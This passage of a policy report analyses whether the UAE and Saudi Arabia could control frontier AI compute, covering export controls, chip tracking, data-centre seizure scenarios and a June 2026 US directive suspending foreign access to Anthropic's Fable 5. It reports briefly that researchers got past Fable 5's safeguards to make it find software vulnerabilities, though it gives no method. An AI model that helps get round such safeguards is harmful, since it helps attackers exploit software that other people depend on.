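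Contracts matter most in ordinary times. A government that breaks one has to pay compensation and will find it harder to attract the next tenant, so it will rarely take capacity a tenant has reserved for something as slow and uncertain as a training run. Domestic ownership doesn't help if the owner has already rented the whole site to a foreign developer.

Almost every middle power fails the permission test for chips it has yet to receive. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a rule, issued by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, that sorted countries into three tiers. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American chips, gave countries under arms embargoes almost none, and capped the computing power that all other countries, including some allies, could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations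 took effect, but the law that made it possible is still in force, so a later administration could bring back something similar well before 2030. The test is therefore worth applying separately to the chips a country has installed and to those it has on order.

A government that wants to train one model needs its computers to keep working for the length of the training run, which could be 100 days or perhaps nine months. To stay at the frontier, it would also need new chips every year or two, which a stock of spare parts can't provide.

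### The June 2026 directive

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can end foreign access to American AI, though the case concerned models, not chips. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

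Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both models from all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available. The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

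Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of about nineteen days. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power to test them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

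The government did not have to justify the order publicly. Just Security notes that it did not release the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a particular product. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

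This was the first time that the United States had enforced export controls on access to a model, and the legal basis was weaker than for chips. The model's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers abroad used it, and Rozenshtein doubts that remote use counts as an "export" under the existing rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the rules to foreign remote access, which suggests that many legislators also doubted that the existing rules covered it. The uncertain legal basis did not help customers in June, because they lost access long before a court could have ruled.

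Europeans disagreed about what the episode meant. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report, citing an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. But a country planning for a crisis still has to consider what Washington can do, not only what it intended this time. The terms for restoring access are also unclear. The settlement took the form of private letters and, as Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out, left no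 published standard for cutting off a model or restoring it.

Chips in a foreign data centre are harder to withdraw than access to a model. Anthropic could comply with the June directive within hours because it controlled the service everyone used to reach its models. A chip that a government has bought, installed and connected to its own network doesn't ordinarily need anything from Nvidia or the US government to keep running. The Commerce Department could stop the next shipment with a letter, and probably repairs and software support as well. It could also make an American company switch off machines that it operates abroad. The directive is therefore good evidence that the US can cut off rented models, and it strongly suggests the same for rented clouds, but it is little evidence that the US could disable machines that pass the ownership and operation tests.

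### What a supplier can do about chips it has sold

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The buyers presumably expect the chips to work without Nvidia's consent, since there would be little point in smuggling them if Nvidia could find and disable any chip it had sold.

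The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require suppliers to verify the location of advanced AI chips through facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

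Signal-based checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within one millisecond proves the chip is less than about 150 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

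Nvidia has started checking the location of its chips before the law requires it. It announced on 30 November that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia also plans to apply worldwide the department's new rules on remote access to servers, although the rules themselves concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). For the permission test, these rules matter more than the location checks because they concern who may use a chip after it has arrived.

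Washington would learn little about a seizure from location checks, because a government that takes over a data centre leaves the chips where they are. Every check would come back normal until the new managers disconnected the site. The bill would also require the government to complete a study of further measures within a year of enactment, including ways to prevent tampering and verify a chip's workload, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department could make such measures compulsory within another two years, or by about the end of 2029 if Congress passed the bill around the end of 2026. Chips with workload checks could reveal an unauthorised training run, and a supplier might be able to make them block it. Machines delivered before then would probably lack these features, which gives a cautious government a reason to buy early.

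### A seizure, step by step

Suppose a government has a large foreign-run AI data centre on its territory. Its relations with the United States break down, and the government decides to use the site for its own training run.

A government would first need a legal order to take control of the computers. This is the easy part, because most states can requisition property in an emergency. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, allows emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones, and would have to do so several times during a 100-day training run. The owner could later demand compensation under an investment treaty, but that would not stop the police from entering the building. The order would bind the local subsidiary and its staff, but not engineers at the parent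 company's headquarters, whose own government might forbid them to help.

The government then has to get into the machines, and the operator could easily lock it out first. Cloud companies typically manage their servers with central software and keep many of the passwords and encryption keys outside the host country. If the operator saw the seizure coming, it could cancel the local accounts, shut down the servers and delete the keys, which would make any stored data unreadable. This might take only hours. Anthropic had no warning of the June directive and still needed only hours to cut off every customer in the world.

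The host government could try to prevent a remote shutdown by cutting the site's outside connections first, but any system that regularly checks in with the operator's headquarters might then stop working. Skilled local engineers with physical access could probably erase many of the servers and install open software, provided that the hardware accepted it. This would likely take weeks on tens of thousands of machines. They would also have to rebuild the software that monitors the network, cooling and storage, perhaps without the designers' documentation. A government that had insisted on trained local staff and its own copies of the keys would have a much better chance, but it would already have had much of the control before the seizure.

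The chips also need to be suitably connected. At each step of training, they process different pieces of data and then combine their corrections to the model's parameters, so that they all start the next step with the same model. A model with 200 billion parameters produces about 400 gigabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes per parameter. Inside a training cluster, very fast links carry this traffic. Two separate sites connected at 100 gigabits per second would need 32 seconds to exchange it. Training on 10 trillion tokens, at 20 million per step, would take 500,000 steps, and the exchanges alone would take about six months.

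Inference can be spread across scattered sites because, unlike training, it doesn't require them to exchange corrections. A country with ten inference sites of 15,000 H100-equivalents each has enough total computing power for a 5e26 FLOP run in 100 days, but it might not be able to complete the run without new links between the sites or training methods that exchange corrections less often. Only sites designed for training, or at least connected like a training cluster, should count in full toward a country's training capacity.

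Even then, the run takes time. The table shows how long it would take at a seized site if every chip worked on it at 40% of its 16-bit speed. Leicht wrote in *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) that most middle-power projects aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, while Stargate UAE should have about 2 million.

| Size of seized site | 5e26 FLOP | 3e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 5 months | 24 years | 160 years |
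| 500,000 | 1 month | 5 years | 32 years |
| 2 million | 1 week | 14 months | 8 years |

Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times. A very large campus could then, in principle, repeat the biggest run of 2025 within a crisis lasting a week or two, but only if the government had already prepared the data, tested its training code on similar machines, and done the experiments to settle the model's design. SK Telecom's consortium spent about four months on its A.X K1 project, including about 73 days of pretraining on 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 2e24 FLOP, 250 times less than the smallest benchmark. Few governments keep a team ready to take over someone else's data centre and start a far larger run the same week.

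A country could not reach the two larger benchmarks in any short crisis, and a partly finished run would not be worth much. An interrupted model may still be usable, but it would miss much of the improvement that comes towards the end of pretraining, when developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model, and in the later training on examples and tasks.

Finally, the machines have to keep working. Failures that hardly matter for inference can stop a whole training run, because the other chips have to wait. If, for illustration, one chip in ten failed each year, a cluster of 145,000 H100s would have about 40 failures a day. The cluster would lose 20 hours a day if each failure stopped the run for half an hour, but only a little over three if the operators could restart it in five minutes. Experienced teams limit these losses by saving the model's state frequently, keeping spare servers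 running, and automating the restart. The people who know how to do this at a particular site are often employees of the foreign operator, and they might leave the country immediately.

Spare parts are a smaller problem for a single run. At the same failure rate, the cluster would lose about 4,000 chips, or less than 3% of the total, in 100 days and about 7% in nine months. A government could buy that many spares in advance. It would also need spare cables, power supplies and pumps, which are cheaper but can just as easily stop the run if they fail. Firmware, the software built into the chips, is less likely to cause problems in a short run, although normally only the manufacturer can issue updates that the chips will accept.

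For most host countries, then, seizing the computers would mainly provide capacity for inference. The government could run an open-weight model it had already downloaded, starting with whichever servers its engineers recovered first. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 35 H100s, or perhaps 64 with working memory included. A recovered site of 100,000 chips could run more than a thousand copies.

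This could matter a great deal in an emergency. Leicht points out that a country can store oil and gas but not the output of AI models, so an interruption affects it immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski consider control over inference achievable for many states, unlike training at the leaders' pace. But a modest national cluster would be enough for that control if the model were already installed and domestic staff were in charge. A country would give up far less by building one than by confronting the United States, and the cluster would be more likely to work in an emergency.

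### Hosting as leverage

A host country may gain more from the threat of interfering with a data center than from seizing it. The foreign tenant has spent billions of dollars on a building it can't move, and it needs the host's electricity, water, permits and visas every day. Leicht suggests that a country with a large share of the world's compute could restrict the supply, much as oil exporters do, and blame energy shortages or necessary repairs. It could also rent capacity to other middle powers that were slow to recognize their need for it. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, it could threaten to change sides and take the chips with it, a move Leicht calls "strategic suicide" in normal times.

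In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon made this argument about mining and oil, describing an "obsolescing bargain" between foreign investors and host countries. Before it builds, the investor has the stronger position because it can go elsewhere. Afterwards it cannot easily withdraw its money, so the host can demand better terms.

AI data centres fit this pattern only partly. An oil state that expelled a foreign company kept the oil. A data centre's building and power supply last for decades, but its chips age quickly and the host can't make new ones. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country with 10% of it that receives no more chips will have 4% after one year and less than 2% after two.

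The host also needs a large share of the world's computing power. Leicht sets a rough threshold of about 5% of world supply, by comparison with a major oil producer, and finds almost no middle power on course to reach it. He thought the United Arab Emirates might be an exception, with 5–10%, but that now looks optimistic, at least for the next few years. If world supply grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 125 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and the 2 million at Stargate UAE would be less than 2% of that.

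A host country could have more leverage over a single tenant. OpenAI expects to have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, enough to power some 12 to 22 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. Stargate UAE would provide roughly a tenth to a sixth of that compute. Losing it suddenly would hurt OpenAI, particularly if the site served customers who couldn't easily switch to another, but the company could move its most important work elsewhere. The US government would have even less reason to give in, because most of American companies' chips are in the United States. Supplying something scarce, such as South Korea's memory chips, may give a country more leverage than hosting a data centre.

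Washington also harms its own interests when it uses its power. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo and China build BeiDou, despite the cost and, in Europe's case, a long alliance with the United States. CNAS draws a similar lesson from its index and urges Washington to make access to American AI more predictable. A host country can appeal to Washington's interest in discouraging alternatives without threatening anyone. But the alternatives to GPS took many years to build, and a country cut off from American chips in 2028 would not have a substitute by 2030.

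A host country can bargain best before the tenant builds. It can ask for a block of chips that a domestic company owns and operates, with a stock of spares and enough fast networking for training. It can also ask for local engineers in key jobs and the right to claim more capacity in an emergency. The American government would have to accept these terms too, and it has its own demands. The Emirates, for instance, accepted export controls and limits on work with China in return for access to American compute. Any chips that a host secures this way count as national compute rather than hosted compute, at least for as long as they last.

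## The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, mostly for American companies to use. In return for hosting them and investing heavily in the US, it has gained the right to buy leading chips for its own AI company, G42. The country's ability to train models independently depends more on G42's share of the chips than on the size of the site.

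### The campus, the cluster and the first two buildings

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE. By December 2026 its builders had finished two buildings, enough for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the buildings as entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use.

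OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the expected start date for the first 200 megawatts, and UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* specified the third quarter. Early 2027 now looks more likely, a short delay for a project that has been through a war.

Even these two buildings are large by the standards of 2025. At the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site, 200 megawatts of IT power supports about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or about 170,000 if the 200 megawatts includes cooling. A 5e26 FLOP run, the size of the largest in 2025, requires 145,000 in the cautious case, so the operators could complete one here in two to three months.

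Epoch AI expects the full cluster to have about 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That date looks optimistic, because the builders would have to add 800 megawatts in 13 months, and the first 200 took about a year and a half. UAE Preferred reports that G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years, which points to late 2028. That would still leave time for a long training run before 2030.

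The first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This fits Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, if the Emirati gigawatt includes power for cooling. At the same price, the campus's other 4 gigawatts would cost another $120 billion.

| Project | Capacity | Status in December 2026 |
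|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 megawatts | Built, commissioning under way |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 megawatts | Builders mobilising for the next phase |
| UAE-US campus, remainder | 4 gigawatts | Planned, with the layout under review |
| Ajman data centre | 100 megawatts | Near delivery |
| Al-Ain campus | 200 megawatts | Framework agreement only |

The last two are separate projects. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is about to deliver the Ajman site, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). A different firm, Centix Global AI, plans the Al-Ain campus, according to *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (MEED, 2026).

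The full 5-gigawatt campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). That implies current demand of about 20 gigawatts, so the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE would add about 5%, and its first two buildings 1%. A grid can usually absorb an extra 5% over two or three years, so electricity is unlikely to hold back Stargate UAE, though a hot country has less spare power in summer, when air conditioning and data-centre cooling both need the most. The other 4 gigawatts would need large new power stations, so electricity could easily hold back the rest of the campus. The Commerce Department's announcement mentions nuclear, solar and gas, but not how much of each.

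### Who builds it and who uses it

Khazna is constructing the buildings, and G42 is paying for them. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies the computers with its GB300 chips, and Cisco provides network security, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

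OpenAI will be the main user of Stargate UAE. In a press release, G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster "for OpenAI". The terms of the wider campus reserve its computing power for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

It is less clear who will own the chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the country, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). But G42 has also received permission to buy chips, which it said would speed up projects including Stargate UAE. Some of the chips in OpenAI's cluster may therefore belong to G42.

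G42 is formally a private company, and Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in it. But G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and the president's brother, so the state could command the company's compute in a crisis almost as easily as its own.

The partners seem to want the campus mainly for inference. In its announcement, the Commerce Department stresses that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres, close enough for quick responses. Distance from users makes no difference to training. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. GB300 computers can also train models, but a very large run needs fast links between them across the whole site, which inference doesn't require.

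### The bargain with Washington

In 2023, the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the Emirates because it feared China could get access to the chips. G42 later agreed to divest from the Chinese company Huawei, which allowed Microsoft's investment to go ahead. The Emirates went further in the 2025 deal, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, Reuters reports in The Straits Times.

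The Emirates kept several important Chinese partnerships while moving closer to American companies, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). The Star reported that some American officials felt the May 2025 accord had too little detail on security.

The Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that each side is supposed to match the other's contributions dollar for dollar. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has promised to match in the US whatever the company builds at home. The Emirates has also invested in computing sites in France and India.

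A draft of the deal would have let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). Two sources gave Reuters the same numbers and said the arrangement might last until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). An earlier American plan had allowed the whole country only about 100,000 chips a year.

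Hawkins and colleagues report that G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times its limit under the Biden administration's last rule. At 100,000 chips a year for three years, G42 would receive 300,000 chips, so each would have to equal 3.3 to 5 H100s on average. A Blackwell chip equals about 2.5, so Hawkins and colleagues probably assumed that later deliveries would be of newer types.

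The permissions that followed were much smaller, or came without a published number.

| Date | Who could buy | What they could buy | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 7,000 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| October 2025 | American companies | Nvidia chips, number not published | – |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
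| July 2026 | The Emirati government, G42 and named American companies | AI chips without a licence | No stated total |

The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with slightly less than a third of the H100's computing power. Microsoft published its own figures, and G42's come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The October licences included nothing for G42, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025).

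These figures can't confirm that G42 gets a fifth of the chips. The American companies' largest licences have no public total, so G42 has more than three quarters of the published total. The one-fifth share comes from anonymous sources describing a draft, although Sacks's "vast majority" is consistent with it.

The July 2026 rule makes such counting less important. The Emirati government, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI no longer need licences for AI chips bound for the country (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the Emirates' help in that year's war. No other Arab state has the same trusted "A:5" status (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

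The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked for the commerce secretary to testify about national security risks. MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment.

A different administration or Congress could easily change course before 2030. The United States took three years, from 2023 to 2026, to go from restricting the Emirates to trusting it. G42 has also accepted continuing supervision. Its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security and compliance rules that the Commerce Department approved, governs how it deploys the chips from the November 2025 licence, and Commerce said it would monitor compliance. Owning chips under these terms gives the Emirates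 more control than renting them would, but G42 could not use them against Washington's wishes without breaking its commitments.

### War and a dispersed campus

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. A training run might take 100 days, so an outage that long could outlast it.

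In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war.

State-backed companies nevertheless kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. But the government began to reconsider the design. Reuters reported in September that the 5-gigawatt project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus.

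Officials were considering air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and some underground buildings. They might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, which are in the country's north and northeast. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. Reuters based this on six anonymous sources and could not establish how advanced the plans were or how they would affect costs and timing. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". This is compatible with the sources' account, since they also expected the first phase to go ahead.

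Spreading a single large training run across several sites makes it harder, but manageably so in a country this small. Cable capacity matters much more than distance, because a signal crosses 200 kilometres of optical fibre in about a thousandth of a second. If a model with 200 billion parameters were trained over 500,000 steps, exchanging corrections to the parameters between sites would add about six months at 100 gigabits per second, but less than two days at 10 terabits per second. A larger model would need proportionally more capacity.

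Outages are a bigger worry. If, for illustration, each of five sites were down one day in fifty, at least one would be down almost one day in ten, stopping any run that needed all five. Software that could continue with four sites would avoid most of this loss, but few teams have experience with it at this scale.

Dispersal is still probably the better choice for a country under missile threat. A successful strike on one of five equal sites would remove a fifth of the compute, while a strike on a single campus could end the run. Attackers could also cut the cables between sites, so the network would need spare routes. This mainly concerns the later phases. Stargate UAE should remain a single cluster, large enough on its own for a run of 7e27 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic.

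### What Emirati teams have trained

The Emirates has experience of training language models, though at a much smaller scale. Several organisations were involved in Falcon, Jais and K2 Think, although Joshi credits all three to G42. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, made Falcon. G42 worked on Jais, a family of Arabic and English models, with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The university also leads the K2 series, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

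The institute trained its largest Falcon model, Falcon 180B, from scratch in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 4e24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The team used up to 4,096 A100 chips, rented from Amazon's cloud. The run showed that an Emirati institute could manage a large training project, but it did not show that the country had the machines for one. Later Falcon models have been smaller.

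In September 2025, the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers started with Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on worked examples and with reinforcement learning. Alibaba had already done the pretraining, which was by far the largest part of the computation. K2 Think therefore shows skill in the later stages of training, but it does not show that the UAE could pretrain such a model itself.

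The university's next main model, K2-V2, closed much of that gap. The December 2025 model has 70 billion parameters, and the university trained it from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 5e24 FLOP, slightly more than was used for Falcon 180B. A second version of K2 Think then used K2-V2 as its base instead of Qwen.

The largest benchmark run of 2025 took about 100 times as much compute as K2-V2. About 1,500 H100-equivalents could repeat the K2-V2 run in 100 days, whereas a 5e26 FLOP run would need 145,000. Scaling up is a difficult engineering problem because failures that happen once a week on a small cluster would happen many times a day on one that large. An Emirati team would probably need at least one run of intermediate size before it attempted the benchmark.

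### What the state could command

The five tests give very different results for Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi government's cloud, and chips that G42 buys and runs itself.

| Test | Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi government cloud | G42's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Probably mostly American | The government | G42 |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Oracle | Core42, if its staff can work without foreign help |
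| Reservation | Mainly OpenAI | Government and regulated industries | G42, unless it rents them out |
| Permission | Washington can give orders to the operators | Washington can give orders to Oracle | Installed chips should keep running, but under American-approved rules |
| Endurance | Poor without the operators' staff | Poor without Oracle's staff | Long enough for one run with good spares, if the site escapes attack |

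Only G42's own chips come close to passing. The government cloud has a budget of $3.5 billion, according to CNAS, but the cloud would be too small to meet any of the benchmarks even if Oracle gave the UAE control of it.

The UAE could have about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in total by 2030. Stargate UAE accounts for 2 million of them. Microsoft plans to spend another $5.5 billion on its Emirati AI and cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2029, which might pay for up to 300,000 if nearly all of it went to AI. The Ajman site and the government cloud would supply most of the rest. This estimate leaves out the Al-Ain project and the later phases of the campus. If all 5 gigawatts of the campus were running, the total could reach 8 to 11 million, but several more gigawatt-scale construction projects would have to start by about August 2027, during a redesign.

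The table below gives three possible chip counts for G42: the 35,000 in its 2025 licence, a fifth of all the chips expected in the country, and its full share under the draft deal.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run, 16-bit | 100-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expected on Emirati soil by 2030 | 2.5 million | 9e27 FLOP | 1.7e28 FLOP |
| G42's 2025 licence | 88,000 | 3e26 FLOP | 6e26 FLOP |
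| A fifth of the expected total | 500,000 | 1.7e27 FLOP | 3.5e27 FLOP |
| G42's full share under the draft deal | 1–1.5 million | 3.5e27–5e27 FLOP | 7e27–1e28 FLOP |

The UAE will most likely control between 88,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents of compute, though the figure could be lower if G42 puts its chips into OpenAI's cluster. The low figure is enough to repeat the largest training run of 2025 with 8-bit arithmetic, or with 16-bit arithmetic in five and a half months. The high figure would also cover the experiments needed beforehand. The full share under the draft deal looks less likely because it assumes imports of 500,000 chips every year, and the country does not yet have the buildings to house them.

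None of these amounts reaches 3e28 FLOP in 100 days. In the best case, with 8-bit arithmetic and nine months of uninterrupted work, a run of that size needs 1.6 million H100-equivalents. All the chips on Emirati soil could do it together if OpenAI and the other tenants gave up theirs and fast links joined the sites. G42's full share would fall just short. Neither could reach the fast benchmark of 2e29 FLOP unless most of the 5-gigawatt campus, which would be foreign-run, is operating by then.

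The Emirates falls short of the slow benchmark for reasons other than money. At Epoch AI's prices, 1.6 million H100-equivalents would cost about $27 billion. Joshi writes that the country has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. CNAS finds that it and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed spending on sovereign AI. Since July 2026, the government has also been able to buy the chips without a licence. If it wants a large national cluster, it has good reason to order one while that rule lasts and to keep the machines separate from OpenAI's.

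The US government would notice an order of that size, and the Emirates has reasons not to upset it. Joshi argues that hosting American computers and investing in American companies has increased Abu Dhabi's leverage, and calls the investments a form of geopolitical insurance. The investments are still growing, and Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Such a stake may help the Emirates keep its access to OpenAI's models, but it would not give the government administrator accounts at Stargate UAE.

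The war has made a break with Washington even less attractive. The government would have to act against the United States to take over Stargate UAE, next to a base that houses American troops and while Iran was threatening the same site. A large training run on G42's own chips, with American consent, seems much more plausible. Under their current agreements, the Emirates would still need that consent to get the next generation of chips.

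## Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has a larger target than the Emirates but far fewer chips in place. Its national AI company, Humain, plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity. In September 2026, Humain's Nvidia cloud ran on 1.1 megawatts. However, American companies control a smaller share of the capacity Saudi Arabia expects by 2030 than they do in the Emirates, so the Saudi state could control about as much compute as Abu Dhabi.

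### Humain and its target

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud computing and develop models. Sixteen months later the company had many American partners and was preparing to go public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). The state oil company Aramco has also bought a stake, which Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts at 49%. The state and the PIF own nearly all of Aramco, so the government still controls Humain.

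The 6-gigawatt target is for 2034. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. If that is all IT power, and the chips are as efficient as those planned for Meta's Hyperion site, it would support about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. That is almost enough for a 3e28 FLOP training run in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic, but most of the capacity is only planned.

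| Project | Capacity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | 1.1 megawatts | Running in September |
| AMD cluster | About 25 megawatts with all 13,000 chips | Running, with deliveries due through 2026 |
| Oxagon, Neom | 100 megawatts | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Out to tender in October |
| Sites with Al Moammar | 250 megawatts, perhaps rising to 1 gigawatt | Humain seeking investors |
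| Main campus | 6 gigawatts | Contractor chosen for early infrastructure work |

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Most of that presumably runs ordinary business software. The Al-Saad tender covers engineering and construction at an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). For the largest site, MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes "early contractor involvement", in which a builder helps with planning before the parties agree on the full scope and price.

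Humain has so far started building a tenth of a gigawatt. American developers take about two years to build a gigawatt site after breaking ground, so Humain would have to start on well over a gigawatt during 2027 to reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

### Who pays

The PIF has about $900 billion in assets and has paid for most of Humain's growth. An adviser told Hancock that the fund now wants its companies to rely less on state money. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said he hopes to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, before most of the construction spending would take place.

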